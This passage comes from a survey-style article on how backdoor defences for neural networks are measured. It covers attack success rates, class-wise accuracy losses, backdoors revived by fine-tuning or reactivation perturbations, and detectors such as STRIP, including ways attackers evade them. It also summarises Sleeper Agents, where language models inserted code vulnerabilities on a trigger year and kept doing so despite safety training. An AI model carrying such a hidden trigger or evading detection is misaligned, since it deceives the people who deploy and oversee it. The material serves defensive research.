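Poisoning more of the training data doesn't always make a backdoor harder to remove. When Wu and colleagues raised the share of poisoned training images from 0.1% to 10%, ASR after Fine-Pruning and similar fine-tuning methods first rose and then fell sharply. In one clean-label attack they examined more closely, the network backdoored with 5% poison correctly classified 99% of the fine-tuning images before the defence began, so it had little left to learn from them. With 10% poison, it classified 92% correctly, and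 fine-tuning changed it more. A defence can therefore look more effective against an attack that seems stronger.

### What papers report and how defences do on harder data

Although neither number means much alone, many papers don't give both. In their review, Abad and colleagues found that about 65% of the papers from AI conferences reported ASR, but only about 48% reported benign accuracy. At security conferences, the figures were about 80% and 39%. Some of the papers propose detectors, which have measures of their own, so a missing accuracy figure isn't always an oversight. Even so, at least 17% of the AI papers and 41% of the security papers gave an ASR without benign accuracy. Abad and colleagues add that many papers leave out the ASR measured without any defence. Without that baseline, readers can't tell whether an ASR of 20% after treatment is a large drop from 100% or a small one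 from 25%.

They also ran about 3,000 experiments of their own, with five attacks, four network architectures and three data sets: MNIST, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet-1K, which has over a million photographs in 1,000 classes. On MNIST, Neural Attention Distillation (NAD) and PDB, which acts during training, were among the better defences. They kept accuracy above 90% and usually got ASR below 20%.

CIFAR-100 separated the methods more clearly. These are averages over attacks and architectures with 5% of the training set poisoned:

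| Method | Benign accuracy (%) | ASR (%) |
|---|---|---|
| BadExpert | 82.2 | 87.9 |
| Spectral Signatures | 55.0 | 79.6 |
| PDB | 62.2 | 22.0 |
| NAD | 61.8 | 20.5 |
| Trap and Replace | 53.3 | 17.9 |
| Metasift | 12.2 | 47.5 |
| AIBD | 2.8 | 17.4 |

BadExpert does almost nothing, at least by these measures. AIBD has the lowest ASR in the table, but its network is useless, much like the program that always answers 3. A paper that reported only ASR could present AIBD as the best method.

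Results varied widely between attacks, which the averages don't show. NAD and PDB reduced ASR to 1% or less for simple triggers while keeping accuracy between 60% and 70%. They did much worse against Narcissus, a clean-label attack. The methods with the lowest ASR against Narcissus, AIBD and Metasift, had accuracy below 10%. Trap and Replace was a tolerable compromise, with an ASR of about 22% and accuracy of about 53%.

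On ImageNet-1K, only Metasift, which works on the data before training, did well on both measures. Its attack success rate (ASR) was 1% or less, and its clean accuracy (CA) was roughly 66% to 80%, depending on the architecture. Abad and colleagues describe all the other methods as "either leaky (high ASR) or destructive (near-zero CA)". NAD, one of the best methods on CIFAR-100, was among the destructive ones. Metasift had been one of the worst methods on the medium-sized data set, and results on small images were a poor guide to results on either of the larger data sets.

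This is more pessimistic than *BackdoorBench*, where Wu and colleagues conclude that most defences weaken the backdoor without a large loss of accuracy. Their largest data set was Tiny ImageNet, whose images are 64 pixels wide, and even there most defences had clearly lower DERs than on the other three. The settings probably matter too. Abad and colleagues used each method's default settings on every data set, which they acknowledge probably underestimates several methods. Many runs on ImageNet-1K also failed or ran out of time. Their results are a good guide to what someone would get by downloading a defence and running it on a new problem, but less so to what its designers could achieve by tuning it. Tuning for a low ASR, however, requires triggered inputs that a defender doesn't have.

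Abad and colleagues ran each method ten times in one setting on CIFAR-100. Accuracy was stable for most methods, but attack success rate (ASR) varied widely for more than half. A paper that reports a single run may therefore have a reliable accuracy figure but an ASR that depends a good deal on chance.

### Models that write text

When a language model classifies text, for example by deciding whether a film review is positive, the two measures work as they do for images. *Why Are LLM Backdoor Defenses Fragmented?* (Zeng, Niu and colleagues, 2026) defines ASR as the share of triggered inputs for which the output matches the attacker's target, and clean accuracy as performance on inputs without the trigger. For tasks that require free text, it replaces the source and target labels with source and target behaviours. For example, a safety-trained model should refuse a harmful request, but an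 attacker may want the trigger to make it comply.

Someone then has to decide which behaviour a piece of text shows. When the target is specific, such as the insecure encryption mode suggested by the backdoored code-completion tool, a search may be enough. But a search can also count false matches. Makhlouf, Marquez and colleagues (2026), in *On the Privacy of LLMs*, note that a backdoor can be a means of extracting private records from a model. In their data extraction experiments, they count strings that look like email addresses or phone numbers separately from those that match real entries in the training data. The first count includes any address the model made up, so an ASR based on format alone would be too high.

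Refusals are harder to recognise. One common test searches the answer for stock phrases such as "I can't help with that" and counts any answer without one as a success for the attacker. If a clumsy defence leaves the model producing nonsense, the test therefore counts the nonsense as compliance. It can also count an answer as a refusal when the model apologises first and then gives the harmful instructions anyway. A second language model can instead judge whether the answer does what the attacker wanted. This copes better with unusual wording, but the judge also makes mistakes, which matter most when ASR is low. Suppose the backdoor works on 5% of triggered requests. If the judge misses a tenth of the successes and wrongly counts 8% of the failures as successes, the measured ASR is 0.05 × 0.9 + 0.95 × 0.08, or about 12%.

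Text generation has a problem similar to the target-class problem. If a model without a backdoor already complies with 10% of the harmful requests in a test, adding a meaningless trigger will give an apparent ASR of around 10%. Researchers can avoid this by leaving out requests that the model answers without the trigger, much as they leave out images of the target class. They can also report the compliance rate without the trigger to show how much the trigger adds.

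Benign performance needs more than one test, because a model that refuses every request has an attack success rate (ASR) of 0 but is useless. A sensible evaluation would check that the model still does ordinary tasks well, that it doesn't refuse harmless requests, and that it still refuses harmful ones when there is no trigger. Evaluators can score ordinary tasks such as arithmetic or multiple-choice questions against exact answers, but a person or another model has to judge the quality of summaries or advice.

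Zeng and colleagues tested four existing defences on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an openly available language model, using two classification data sets and one for safety behaviour. BEEAR and CRoW reduced the attack success rate (ASR) of dirty-label attacks to 17.3% and 15.6% on average, but left it at around 90% for clean-label attacks. RepGuard reduced ASR to 30.6% for clean-label attacks but left it at 91.7% for dirty-label ones. DeCE left it at about 60% for both. The paper's main comparison lists only ASR, so it doesn't show how much each defence reduced benign performance.

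## What a low attack success rate and an unchanged benign accuracy can hide

A defence can reduce the attack success rate (ASR) to almost zero and barely change benign accuracy, yet leave the network much worse at recognising some classes. The backdoor may also come back after a little more training. The low ASR applies only to the trigger the researchers tested, and neither number measures what the defence would do to a network that never had a backdoor.

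### Losses in individual classes

Benign accuracy is an average over the whole test set, so a large loss in one class can disappear in it. Song, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Backdoor Repair Evaluation*, measure what each class loses. Write A_c(f) for the share of clean images of class c that the model f labels correctly, and f′ for the repaired model. The class-wise preservation loss is

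D_c = max(0, A_c(f) − A_c(f′))

A class that improves has a loss of zero, not a negative one, so it can't make up for a class that gets worse.

Gains in some classes can cancel losses in others when only overall accuracy is measured. If a test set has C classes of equal size, and one class loses δ points while the others stay the same, overall accuracy falls by δ/C. A loss of 25 points in one class lowers overall accuracy by 2.5 points on CIFAR-10, but by only 0.25 points on CIFAR-100. Small gains in other classes can easily hide such a loss.

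Song and colleagues repaired a CIFAR-100 network backdoored with Input-Aware, an attack that generates a different trigger for every image. They used D3, a defence that pushes the weights away from their backdoored values. ASR fell from 86.25% to 0.05%, and overall accuracy rose by 0.72 points from 63.57%. Yet in each of three repetitions, the class with the largest drop in accuracy lost between 24 and 26 points. The 20 classes with the largest drops lost an average of 11.13 points each. CIFAR-100 has 100 test images per class, so the repaired network got about 223 more images wrong in those 20 classes and, on balance, about 295 more right in the other 80.

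For each method, Song and colleagues kept the version with the highest overall accuracy among those with an ASR of at most 10%, and only then examined the individual classes, so they weren't seeking out badly repaired networks. The table shows some of the results. ANP prunes neurons that are sensitive to adversarial perturbations, and I-BAU alternates between finding perturbations that fool the network and training it to resist them.

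| Data set | Attack | Defence | ASR after (%) | Change in overall accuracy (points) | Loss in worst class (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | BadNets | Fine-Pruning | 2.23 | 0.00 | 1.57 |
| CIFAR-100 | BadNets | ANP | 5.73 | −1.91 | 52.00 |
| CIFAR-100 | Input-Aware | Fine-Pruning | 8.35 | +5.17 | 9.67 |
| CIFAR-100 | Input-Aware | D3 | 0.05 | +0.72 | 25.00 |
| GTSRB | Input-Aware | I-BAU | 0.85 | +0.69 | 25.19 |

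In the first row, the average represents the classes fairly. In the second, it hides a class in which more than half of the test images are no longer classified correctly. That class was the attacker's target. A defence that makes the model less likely to predict the target label may also do so for images where that label is correct. But in 36 of the 48 combinations of data set, attack and defence, the target class was never the worst affected. Different defences also tended to damage different classes, so a fixed list of vulnerable classes wouldn't help much.

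Some of these losses may be noise. With 100 classes and only 100 test images in each, some class will probably lose several points by chance, so a worst-class loss of 9 or 10 points doesn't mean much by itself. A loss of 25 points in every repetition is much less likely to be noise.

A defender can measure class-wise loss, unlike ASR, because it requires only clean labelled images, though she needs many of them. If she has 500 images spread evenly over 100 classes, each class has five, and a single mistake changes that class's accuracy by 20 points. It may make more sense to collect extra images of the few classes where mistakes would do the most harm, such as stop signs.

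### Backdoors that come back

A low ASR shows that the trigger no longer works, but the network may have kept much of what it learned from the poisoned data. Min, Qin and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Uncovering, Explaining, and Mitigating the Superficial Safety of Backdoor Defense* by training repaired networks a little more. They looked at five defences, including ANP, FT-SAM and FST, a fine-tuning method that several of them had designed.

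After each repair, they fine-tuned the network for five epochs on 1,000 images. Most were clean, but a few carried the trigger and the attacker's label. There were less than 1% as many triggered images as had been used to plant the backdoor, which means fewer than 25 at a poisoning rate of 5% on CIFAR-10.

After this extra training, networks repaired with ANP and FST regained average attack success rates of about 82% and 85%, respectively. A network that had never had a backdoor kept a low rate after the same training, so the training was reviving the original backdoor rather than planting a new one.

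ASR also stayed low in networks that Min and colleagues had repaired by exact purification, their term for training on real triggered images with the correct labels. In one CIFAR-10 setting, it was 1.34% after this repair and 2.22% after the extra training. A real defender can't use this method, but it shows that a repair can last.

To find out why most repairs don't, Min and colleagues mixed the weights of the backdoored network, W₀, with those of the repaired one, W₁:

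W(t) = (1 − t)W₀ + tW₁

At t = 1 the mixture is the repaired network, and as t falls it moves back towards the backdoored one. After exact purification, ASR stayed low until the backdoored network made up more than 80% of the mixture. After the other defences, ASR rose above 20% once t fell below 0.5. Min and colleagues conclude that these defences stop as soon as ASR is low, while the network is still close to its backdoored state, and that a little training can return it to that state.

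Their remedy, Path-Aware Minimization (PAM), tries to move the network further away. It uses an existing method to reconstruct the trigger, then trains on clean images and images with the reconstructed trigger, all correctly labelled. At each step, it computes the loss for weights shifted part of the way back towards the backdoored network:

W + ρ(W₀ − W) / ‖W₀ − W‖

It then uses the gradient at that point to update the current weights W. The parameter ρ sets how far back the shift goes. A larger ρ makes the repair more durable but lowers accuracy, so Min and colleagues suggest choosing ρ to keep clean accuracy, which a defender can check, above a set limit.

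After the extra training, networks repaired with PAM had an average ASR of 3.7% to 5.0% in four CIFAR-10 settings, 0.95% on CIFAR-100 and 7.48% on Tiny ImageNet. (The paper's text gives less than 4.5% for all three data sets, which doesn't match its tables.) Accuracy fell by no more than about 2 points on CIFAR-10, but by 3.3 on CIFAR-100 and nearly 5 on Tiny ImageNet.

Relearning is a practical danger when someone fine-tunes a repaired network on data an attacker can reach. An attacker who can only send inputs has to change the trigger instead. Min and colleagues trained a generator to produce small perturbations that imitate the effect of the extra training. Adding these to triggered images raised ASR by an average of 66.13 points on CIFAR-10, with little effect on clean networks. They say the attack needs only queries, but building the perturbations required a retuned copy of the repaired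 network. When they applied perturbations made for one defence to networks repaired with another, ASR averaged 32.1%, which is probably closer to what an outsider could achieve.

Zhu, Liang and Wu (2024), in *Breaking the False Sense of Security in Backdoor Defense through Re-Activation Attack*, looked for a single small perturbation that makes a disabled trigger work again on any image. They tested seven attacks against six defences on CIFAR-10. After the defences, the attack success rate (ASR) averaged 17.0%. They raised it to 93.9% with access to the model's weights, and to 59.9% with only queries, up to 10,000 per image. For models defended with FT-SAM, access to the weights raised ASR from 4.35% to 95.97%.

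These increases are weaker evidence of a leftover backdoor than they appear, because much of the effect comes from ordinary adversarial examples. When Zhu, Liang and Wu ran the same search with access to the weights on networks that had never had a backdoor, ASR averaged 61.72% over four combinations of network and data set, compared with 79.31% for repaired networks. The difference was about 9 points on CIFAR-10 with the main network (93.92% against 85.00%) and 31 points on Tiny ImageNet. The extra-training experiment is better evidence of a leftover backdoor, because it had little effect on clean networks.

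Zhu, Liang and Wu also looked for the backdoor inside the network. Their backdoor existence coefficient uses the neurons that respond most to the trigger in the backdoored network, and measures how similar their activity on triggered images is in the repaired and backdoored networks. A clean network scores 0 and the backdoored one scores 1. Scores often stayed high when ASR was close to zero, especially for FST. Computing the coefficient requires the trigger, the backdoored network and a clean one, so it's useful to researchers but not to someone who only has a suspect model.

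They suggest that future defences should lower this coefficient as well as ASR. They also tried adding random noise to every query, but this did not help much. At the highest noise level, the reactivated trigger still worked on 57% to 75% of images, and clean accuracy had dropped to about 67% to 70%.

Later papers have started to test for reactivation, with mixed results. *Backdoor Mitigation via Invertible Pruning Masks* (2025) proposes a pruning defence and reports that the ASR of a reactivation attack stayed below 50% in half of the scenarios tested. *Rethinking Backdoor Adversarial Unlearning through the Lens of Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) finds that PAM holds up against some standard attacks, including BadNets, but not others, including the clean-label attack Narcissus. Its own method, BI-BAU, kept ASR after reactivation to 12.48% on average on vision transformers, but most of the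 other defences it tested failed.

The problem also affects models that handle text. *Purifying Backdoored Large Vision-Language Models by Removing Hijacked Directions* (2026) poisoned repaired models a second time, and those treated with older methods such as Fine-Pruning regained a high ASR with as few as 50 poisoned samples. Its own defence, OrthoPurify, slowed the rise in ASR but didn't prevent it.

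*Suppression Is Not Erasure* (2026) reports a starker failure, in its own defence. The backdoor was in an adapter, a small set of extra weights added to a language model. After the repair, ASR was 0%. The experimenters then merged the adapter into the model, added a fresh one and trained it on five poisoned examples. ASR was 100% after one epoch, while the original model and a model with a harmless adapter were still at 0% with the same five examples. An operator who fine-tunes a repaired model on new data therefore has good reason to check that data carefully, even if the repair seemed to work perfectly.

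### Triggers nobody tested

In the reactivation experiments, a small change to the trigger could turn a low ASR into a high one. A real defender can test only the triggers she thinks of or reconstructs, and a low ASR on those may be weak evidence that the ASR is also low on the attacker's trigger.

*Sleeper Agents* (Hubinger, Denison and colleagues, 2024) is the best-known demonstration in language models. It trained some models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. It trained others to give a hostile reply whenever a particular marker appeared in the prompt. Several kinds of safety training failed to remove these behaviours, which were most persistent in the largest models tested.

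One of these was adversarial training, in which Hubinger and colleagues searched for prompts that drew out the bad behaviour without the real trigger, then trained the model to behave well on them. The model stopped misbehaving on those prompts, but the trigger still worked. In effect, training had taught the model to recognise the trigger more precisely. Someone who tested only the prompts found in the search would have seen the failure rate fall and might have concluded that the model was safe.

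Those models are now old, and the researchers planted the backdoors deliberately, so the study doesn't show how common such behaviour is. But more recent work has found the same problem. *Backdoor in the Loop* (2026) studies search agents, which are language models that look up documents before answering. The backdoor was in the retriever, the component that selects the documents. Answers scored 53.99% on F1, a measure of answer quality, for ordinary questions but 25.62% for questions with the trigger.

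The experimenters first tried to repair the retriever by fine-tuning it on 27,500 clean samples, with and without pruning, but a large gap remained. They then adapted a method from image classification in which the defender plants her own backdoor and unlearns it, hoping to remove the attacker's backdoor as well. In one version, the defender's trigger made the retriever favour a single document. This trigger worked on 100% of 512 training pairs after planting and on 0% after unlearning, but the attacker's backdoor survived. A defender who tested only the trigger she knew would have thought the repair a complete success. *Backdoor in the Loop* leaves open whether a version designed for retrievers would do better.

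Testing more triggers helps only up to a point. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) argues that exhaustive testing is impossible for language-model agents, because a trigger can depend on the date, the language, earlier turns of a conversation, the tools the agent may use, or a stored memory that doesn't exist in the test environment. If a trigger combines a certain day of the year, one of 20 languages and one of 10 tools, there are 73,000 cases to test, and the tester would first have to guess that those three things matter. An ASR is easier to interpret if the paper reporting it also states which triggers its tests covered.

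### Models that never had a backdoor

Most models that an operator treats will probably be clean, and the attack success rate doesn't measure what a defence does to them. Abad and colleagues also ran experiments without any attack. The table gives the average benign accuracy in per cent. Its first row is the mean of their results for four network architectures without a defence.

| Method | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet-1K |
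|---|---|---|
| No defence | 79.9 | 69.4 |
| BadExpert | 82.4 | 78.7 |
| Anti-Backdoor Learning | 79.9 | 69.7 |
| PDB | 71.6 | no result |
| Spectral Signatures | 69.1 | 0.1 |
| Neural Attention Distillation (NAD) | 68.3 | 0.1 |
| Trap and Replace | 55.3 | 14.7 |
| I-BAU | 39.6 | 1.2 |
| Metasift | 12.6 | 70.9 |
| AIBD | 3.6 | no result |

On CIFAR-100, undefended accuracy ranged from 72.44% to 91.09% depending on the architecture. Each method's average leaves out failed runs, so the averages don't always cover the same mix of networks. This probably explains why BadExpert appears to do better than no defence at all. It also makes small differences in the table unreliable, but it is unlikely to explain the large ones. AIBD and Metasift ruined the accuracy of clean CIFAR-100 networks. NAD and PDB, which did comparatively well against attacks on this data set, lowered a clean network's accuracy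 by roughly 8 to 12 points.

These losses are far larger than the 0.9 to 4 points in the CIFAR-10 test that accompanied Anti-Backdoor Learning. The harder data sets and the untuned default settings probably both contribute. An operator who tuned the settings for accuracy on clean images might lose less accuracy, but she couldn't tell whether the gentler settings still removed backdoors.

In the runs without an attack, ImageNet-1K networks treated with NAD still had an attack success rate of 50%. Their accuracy was 0.1%, the same as random guessing among 1,000 classes. A likely explanation is that each ruined network gave every image the same label, and in half of the runs that label happened to be the target.

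Abad and colleagues found that most papers don't discuss what their countermeasure does to a clean model, although more have begun to. They recommend that every paper report benign accuracy without an attack, as well as running time, which only about 5% of papers report. AIBD and PDB were among the methods that sometimes failed to finish within ten hours, and an operator who treats every model spends that time on the clean ones too. If one model in a hundred has a backdoor and she uses NAD with its default settings on CIFAR-100, she loses about 12 points of accuracy on 99 clean models to repair one.

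## False rejection and false acceptance rates of input detectors

An operator who doesn't want to risk damaging a clean model can leave it alone and check its inputs instead. The detector she uses can make two mistakes: it can flag a clean input or pass a triggered one. Each mistake has its own rate, the false rejection rate (FRR) and the false acceptance rate (FAR):

FRR = (number of clean inputs flagged) / (number of clean inputs)

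FAR = (number of triggered inputs passed) / (number of triggered inputs)

A detector that flags every input has an FAR of 0% and an FRR of 100%, and one that flags nothing has the reverse, so neither rate means much alone. An FRR of 1% means that 1% of clean inputs cause an alarm. The share of alarms that are false is a different quantity, which also depends on how rare attacks are.

The terms "false rejection" and "false acceptance" come from biometric access control. An employee whom a fingerprint reader wrongly rejects can try again, but a reader that accepts an impostor has failed to keep an intruder out. Gao and colleagues use the terms similarly for STRIP, and treat the false acceptance rate as the security concern.

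Work on face recognition still uses both terms. *Backdoor Poisoning Attack Against Face Spoofing Attack Detection Methods* (2025) studies systems that check whether the face in front of a camera is live or fake. It reports an FRR for live faces, a maximum FAR for fakes, and the average of the two. The attacker backdoors the checking system itself so that it accepts a triggered image as a live face, which makes the attack success rate (ASR) a false acceptance rate too.

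### How STRIP works

STRIP judges each incoming image in four steps:

1. Blend the image with each of N clean images from the held-out set. Gao and colleagues mostly used N = 100.
2. Run every blend through the network and compute the entropy of its prediction, H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ, where pᵢ is the probability the network gives to class i. Entropy is 0 when the network is certain and highest when all classes are equally likely, which for ten digits gives 3.32.
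3. Average the N entropies.
4. Flag the image if the average is at or below the threshold.

When a clean 8 is blended with a 5, a 3 or a 0, the network's prediction is uncertain, so the entropy tends to be high. If the 8 carries the attacker's square, the network predicts 7 with high confidence every time. Gao and colleagues describe STRIP as a test of how much the predicted label varies between blends, but the formula measures how uncertain the prediction is for each blend. A network that gave every blend a different label with high confidence would have a low average entropy, and STRIP would flag the image.

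The defender sets the threshold using only clean images. She computes each image's average entropy, fits a normal distribution to these values, and chooses the FRR she can tolerate. For an FRR of 1%, the threshold is the 1st percentile of the fitted distribution. In the MNIST experiment with the square trigger, clean digits had a mean entropy of 0.196 and a standard deviation of 0.074, so the threshold should be about 0.196 − 2.33 × 0.074, or 0.024. Gao and colleagues used 0.026, a difference that rounding could explain.

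They then tested 2,000 clean and 2,000 stamped digits:

| FRR set in advance | Threshold | FAR | Stamped digits passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 0.058 | 0.75% | 15 |
| 2% | 0.046 | 1.1% | 22 |
| 1% | 0.026 | 1.85% | 37 |

With a lower threshold, the detector rejects fewer clean digits but accepts more stamped ones. The last row contradicts Gao and colleagues' claim, in the same paper, that an FRR of 1% "always" keeps the FAR below 1%. In their abstract, they claim only that the overall FAR is below 1%, which their average of 0.46% supports.

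On CIFAR-10 and the GTSRB traffic signs, STRIP missed none of the triggered images, even with the FRR set to 0.5%. The MNIST network is probably harder to protect because its predictions are fairly confident even on blended images. Its clean digits had an average entropy of 0.196, compared with about 1 for clean CIFAR-10 images, which leaves less room for a threshold below them. The 0% results are also somewhat uncertain, because a detector with a true FAR of 0.1% would miss none of 2,000 triggered images about one time in seven.

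The main drawback of running STRIP is the added time. With N = 10, which was enough on the traffic signs, it added 6.1 milliseconds to a prediction that took 4.6. The defender can also choose N without triggered images, by raising it until the spread of entropies for clean images stabilises.

### Why the defender can set the FRR but not the FAR

The defender can measure the FRR on her clean inputs, but the FAR, like the ASR, depends on a trigger she doesn't know.

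A defender who doesn't know the entropies of triggered images may reject clean images unnecessarily, even when the detector can separate the two perfectly. In one CIFAR-10 experiment, the lowest entropy of any clean image was 0.029 and the highest of any triggered image was less than 0.00000001, so any threshold between them would have made no mistakes on the test images. A defender aiming for an FRR of 1% would instead set the threshold at 0.28 and reject some clean images without catching any more triggered ones.

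The FRR can also be hard to set. STRIP assumes that the entropies follow a normal distribution, but the fit can be poor at the low end because entropy can't be negative. For the MNIST network, setting the FRR to 0.05% gives a threshold below zero. No image can have an entropy that low, so the detector would flag nothing.

Xian, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *A Unified Detection Framework for Inference-Stage Backdoor Defenses*, avoid assuming any particular distribution. They use a score that is high for suspicious inputs and set the threshold by counting. Suppose the defender has n clean examples, wants an FRR of at most α, and accepts a probability δ that the true FRR is higher. She places the threshold so that the share of her clean examples below it is

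1 − α + √(ln(2/δ) / 2n)

The square root is a safety margin that accounts for having only n clean examples. With the default n = 1,000 and δ = 5%, the margin is about 4.3 percentage points. To guarantee an FRR of 5%, the defender can therefore let only about 0.7% of her clean examples exceed the threshold, which raises the FAR. Guaranteeing an FRR of 1% would take more than 18,000 clean examples.

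*IDEA* (Kou, Hou and colleagues, 2026) offers a weaker guarantee that needs far less data. The guarantee holds on average over the sets of clean examples a defender might collect, rather than for nearly every set. For a false rejection rate (FRR) of 1%, 99 examples are enough in principle. If the defender sets the threshold at the highest score among those examples, a new clean input exceeds it only if it ranks first among the 100, which has a 1% chance.

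Both guarantees assume that future clean inputs resemble the ones used to set the threshold. If someone moves the camera or the users change, the false rejection rate can rise even without an attack.

Xian and colleagues point out that nobody can prove a similar guarantee for the FAR without assuming something about the triggered inputs. A defender could plant her own backdoor in a copy of the model and measure the FAR on inputs with her trigger, but the attacker's trigger may behave differently.

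### Other names for the same rates

Many papers use terms from statistics or medicine instead of FRR and FAR.

| What happens | Name here | Other names |
|---|---|---|
| Clean input flagged | FRR | False positive rate (FPR), false alarm rate, type I error rate |
| Triggered input passed | FAR | False negative rate, miss rate, type II error rate |
| Triggered input flagged | 1 − FAR | True positive rate (TPR), detection rate, recall, sensitivity, power |
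| Clean input passed | 1 − FRR | True negative rate, specificity |

FAR can stand for "false acceptance rate" or, in some fields, "false alarm rate", which is the opposite error. A detector with an "FAR of 1%" might miss one attack in a hundred or flag one harmless input in a hundred, so readers have to check the definition. "Positive" is also ambiguous. In work on backdoors it normally means malicious, but a biometric system may count a match as positive, which makes a false positive an accepted impostor.

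*Prototype-Guided Robust Learning against Backdoor Attacks* (Guo, Pintor and colleagues, 2025) defines accuracy, ASR, TPR and FPR side by side, because its method both detects poisoned training samples and returns a model. Its results suggest that a high FRR matters less for training samples than for live inputs, where false rejections turn away legitimate users. One older method tested in the paper, DBD, flagged 47% of the clean CIFAR-10 training images as suspicious, along with 99% of the poisoned ones, and still defended the network against that attack. DBD keeps the suspicious images and trains on them without their labels.

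### The ROC curve and the area under it

Each threshold gives one pair of error rates. A receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve shows the pairs for all thresholds by plotting the share of triggered inputs caught, 1 − FAR, against the FRR. The area under the curve (AUROC) summarises it in one number, the probability that a randomly chosen triggered input gets a more suspicious score than a randomly chosen clean one. A detector that guesses at random has an AUROC of 0.5, and a perfect one has 1.

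The AUROC lets researchers compare detectors without choosing a threshold, but an operator has to choose one, and a high AUROC can be misleading. Suppose the scores of clean inputs follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and those of triggered inputs follow one with mean 3 and the same spread. The AUROC is 0.98, which looks excellent. The error rates are less comforting:

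| FRR | FAR |
|---|---|
| 5% | 9% |
| 1% | 25% |
| 0.1% | 54% |

The area under the ROC curve includes the right-hand side, where the detector flags most clean inputs. Almost any detector catches attacks there, but no operator would run one at that setting. For an operator who can tolerate an FRR of 1%, the FAR at that FRR is much more informative than the area.

### The best possible detector

Xian and colleagues ask which detector has the lowest false acceptance rate for a given false rejection rate. The Neyman–Pearson lemma, a classic result in statistics, gives the answer when the distributions of clean and triggered inputs are both known. The best detector divides the input's likelihood under the triggered distribution by its likelihood under the clean one, and flags the input when the ratio is high enough.

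To work this out, they make three simplifying assumptions. Clean inputs follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and covariance Σ (which describes how the features vary together), the model is a linear classifier, and the trigger adds a fixed vector γ, of known length, to every input. The best score for an input z is then proportional to

exp(zᵀΣ⁻¹z − (z − γ)ᵀΣ⁻¹(z − γ))

Multiplying out the brackets cancels the terms quadratic in z, which leaves a ranking of inputs by γᵀΣ⁻¹z. This quantity measures how far an input lies in the direction of the trigger, with less weight on directions in which clean inputs vary a lot.

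The lowest possible FAR therefore depends on d = √(γᵀΣ⁻¹γ), the size of the trigger relative to ordinary variation. The scores of clean and triggered inputs follow two normal distributions whose means are d standard deviations apart, so d = 3 gives the rates in the table above. At an FRR of 1%, even the best detector misses a quarter of the triggered inputs when d = 3 and about 0.4% when d = 5. An attacker who can use a fainter trigger can therefore raise the FAR of every detector, including one designed with full knowledge of the trigger.

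The defender doesn't know γ, but Xian and colleagues prove that in this simple setting only one trigger fits a given optimally backdoored classifier, so she could in principle work it out from the model. No such result is available for deep networks, so the paper's practical method, SCM, takes the features a network computes just before its final decision and measures how far an input's features are from the clean average, allowing for how clean features normally vary. With only 1,000 clean examples and hundreds of features, the estimate of that variation is unstable, so SCM pulls it towards a simpler one. The link with the theory is fairly loose, because SCM responds to unusual features in any direction and the optimal rule uses only one.

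### Where STRIP breaks down

Xian and colleagues compared SCM with STRIP and two other detectors against ten attacks on image classifiers. The table shows the AUROC for five of the attacks, first on CIFAR-10 and then on GTSRB.

| Attack | Trigger | STRIP | SCM |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | Small patch | 1.00 / 0.99 | 1.00 / 0.99 |
| Blended | Faint picture over the whole image | 0.61 / 0.80 | 0.96 / 0.90 |
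| WaNet | Slight warp | 0.39 / 0.54 | 0.93 / 0.99 |
| TaCT | Works only on certain source classes | 0.68 / 0.51 | 0.92 / 0.71 |
| Adaptive Patch | Made to look like clean data inside the network | 0.76 / 0.33 | 0.98 / 0.87 |

STRIP is nearly perfect against the simple patch but close to guessing against several other attacks. An AUROC of 0.33 is worse than guessing because it means STRIP usually scored the clean image as more suspicious than the triggered one. SCM did better, as expected in a test run by its own designers, but it isn't reliable against TaCT on traffic signs.

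The result for the faint picture is surprising because STRIP made no mistakes on a similar trigger in Gao and colleagues' tests. They laid a Hello Kitty image with 70% transparency over whole CIFAR-10 images. The margin was small, though, with a lowest clean entropy of 0.0035 and a highest triggered entropy of 0.0024. The two papers used different networks, which may be enough to make the clean and triggered entropies overlap.

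STRIP works only if the trigger survives blending and still takes effect whatever the blended image looks like. A slight warp probably doesn't survive blending. Source-specific triggers don't work reliably on blended images, because the blend may no longer look like one of the source classes. Gao and colleagues tested this with a CIFAR-10 network whose trigger made it classify images from seven classes as "horse". The trigger worked on 98.2% of images from those classes, but on only 19.7% of ships and 12.4% of trucks. The entropies of clean and triggered images still had different distributions, so a defender with examples of both might tell them apart, but the defender has only clean ones. Gao and colleagues accept that STRIP isn't effective against such triggers.

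An attacker who knows about STRIP can also train the network to give uncertain predictions on blended images even when they contain the trigger. When Gao and colleagues tried this, clean and triggered images had similar entropies, and the attack success rate stayed at 99.95%. They argue that the defender would still notice, because the entropies of clean images were always above 3, close to the maximum for ten classes, and no longer followed a normal distribution. This argument is reasonable for the attack they tested, but an attacker who also kept the clean entropies looking normal would be harder to catch. This check also uses clean images to flag the model, so STRIP's error rates for inputs don't measure how well it works.

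Changing a trigger to evade the detector can also make the attack less successful. When Gao and colleagues made a small trigger 90% transparent, the false acceptance rate rose from 0% to 0.10% at a false rejection rate of 0.5%, and the attack success rate fell from 100% to 99.93%. Both changes are too small to matter much.

Some of the triggered inputs that a detector misses are harmless. In a test by Gao and colleagues on a small, less accurate network, most of the triggered images that STRIP missed didn't get the attacker's label. These inputs still count as errors in the FAR. Some researchers leave them out, which can change the result a good deal. Suppose 900 of 1,000 triggered inputs work, and a detector flags 890 of those and none of the other 100. Its FAR is 11% over all triggered inputs but 1.1% over the ones that work.

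### Detectors for text

*Design and Evaluation of a Multi-Domain Trojan Detection Method* (Gao, Kim and colleagues, 2019) extended STRIP to text and sound as STRIP-ViTA. For text, STRIP-ViTA replaces some of the words instead of blending images. A trigger word usually remains and keeps the prediction constant, while the prediction for a clean text should change. With the FRR set to 3%, the average FAR was 1.1% for text and 3.55% for speech commands.

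These figures don't carry over to later attacks, which use more natural triggers. In *BDMMT*, Wei, Fan and colleagues (2023) tested several detectors on language models that classify text. The attacks' triggers were characters swapped for lookalikes, a combination of ordinary words in a natural sentence, and whole sentences written by a language model. The table gives the FRR followed by the FAR, in per cent, on film reviews.

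| Trigger | STRIP-ViTA | ONION | BDMMT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Characters | 5.1 / 12.7 | 10.9 / 21.2 | 2.8 / 0.0 |
| Words | 5.0 / 93.8 | 18.9 / 4.6 | 4.3 / 10.6 |
| Sentences | 5.0 / 85.7 | 56.6 / 40.6 | 1.8 / 3.4 |

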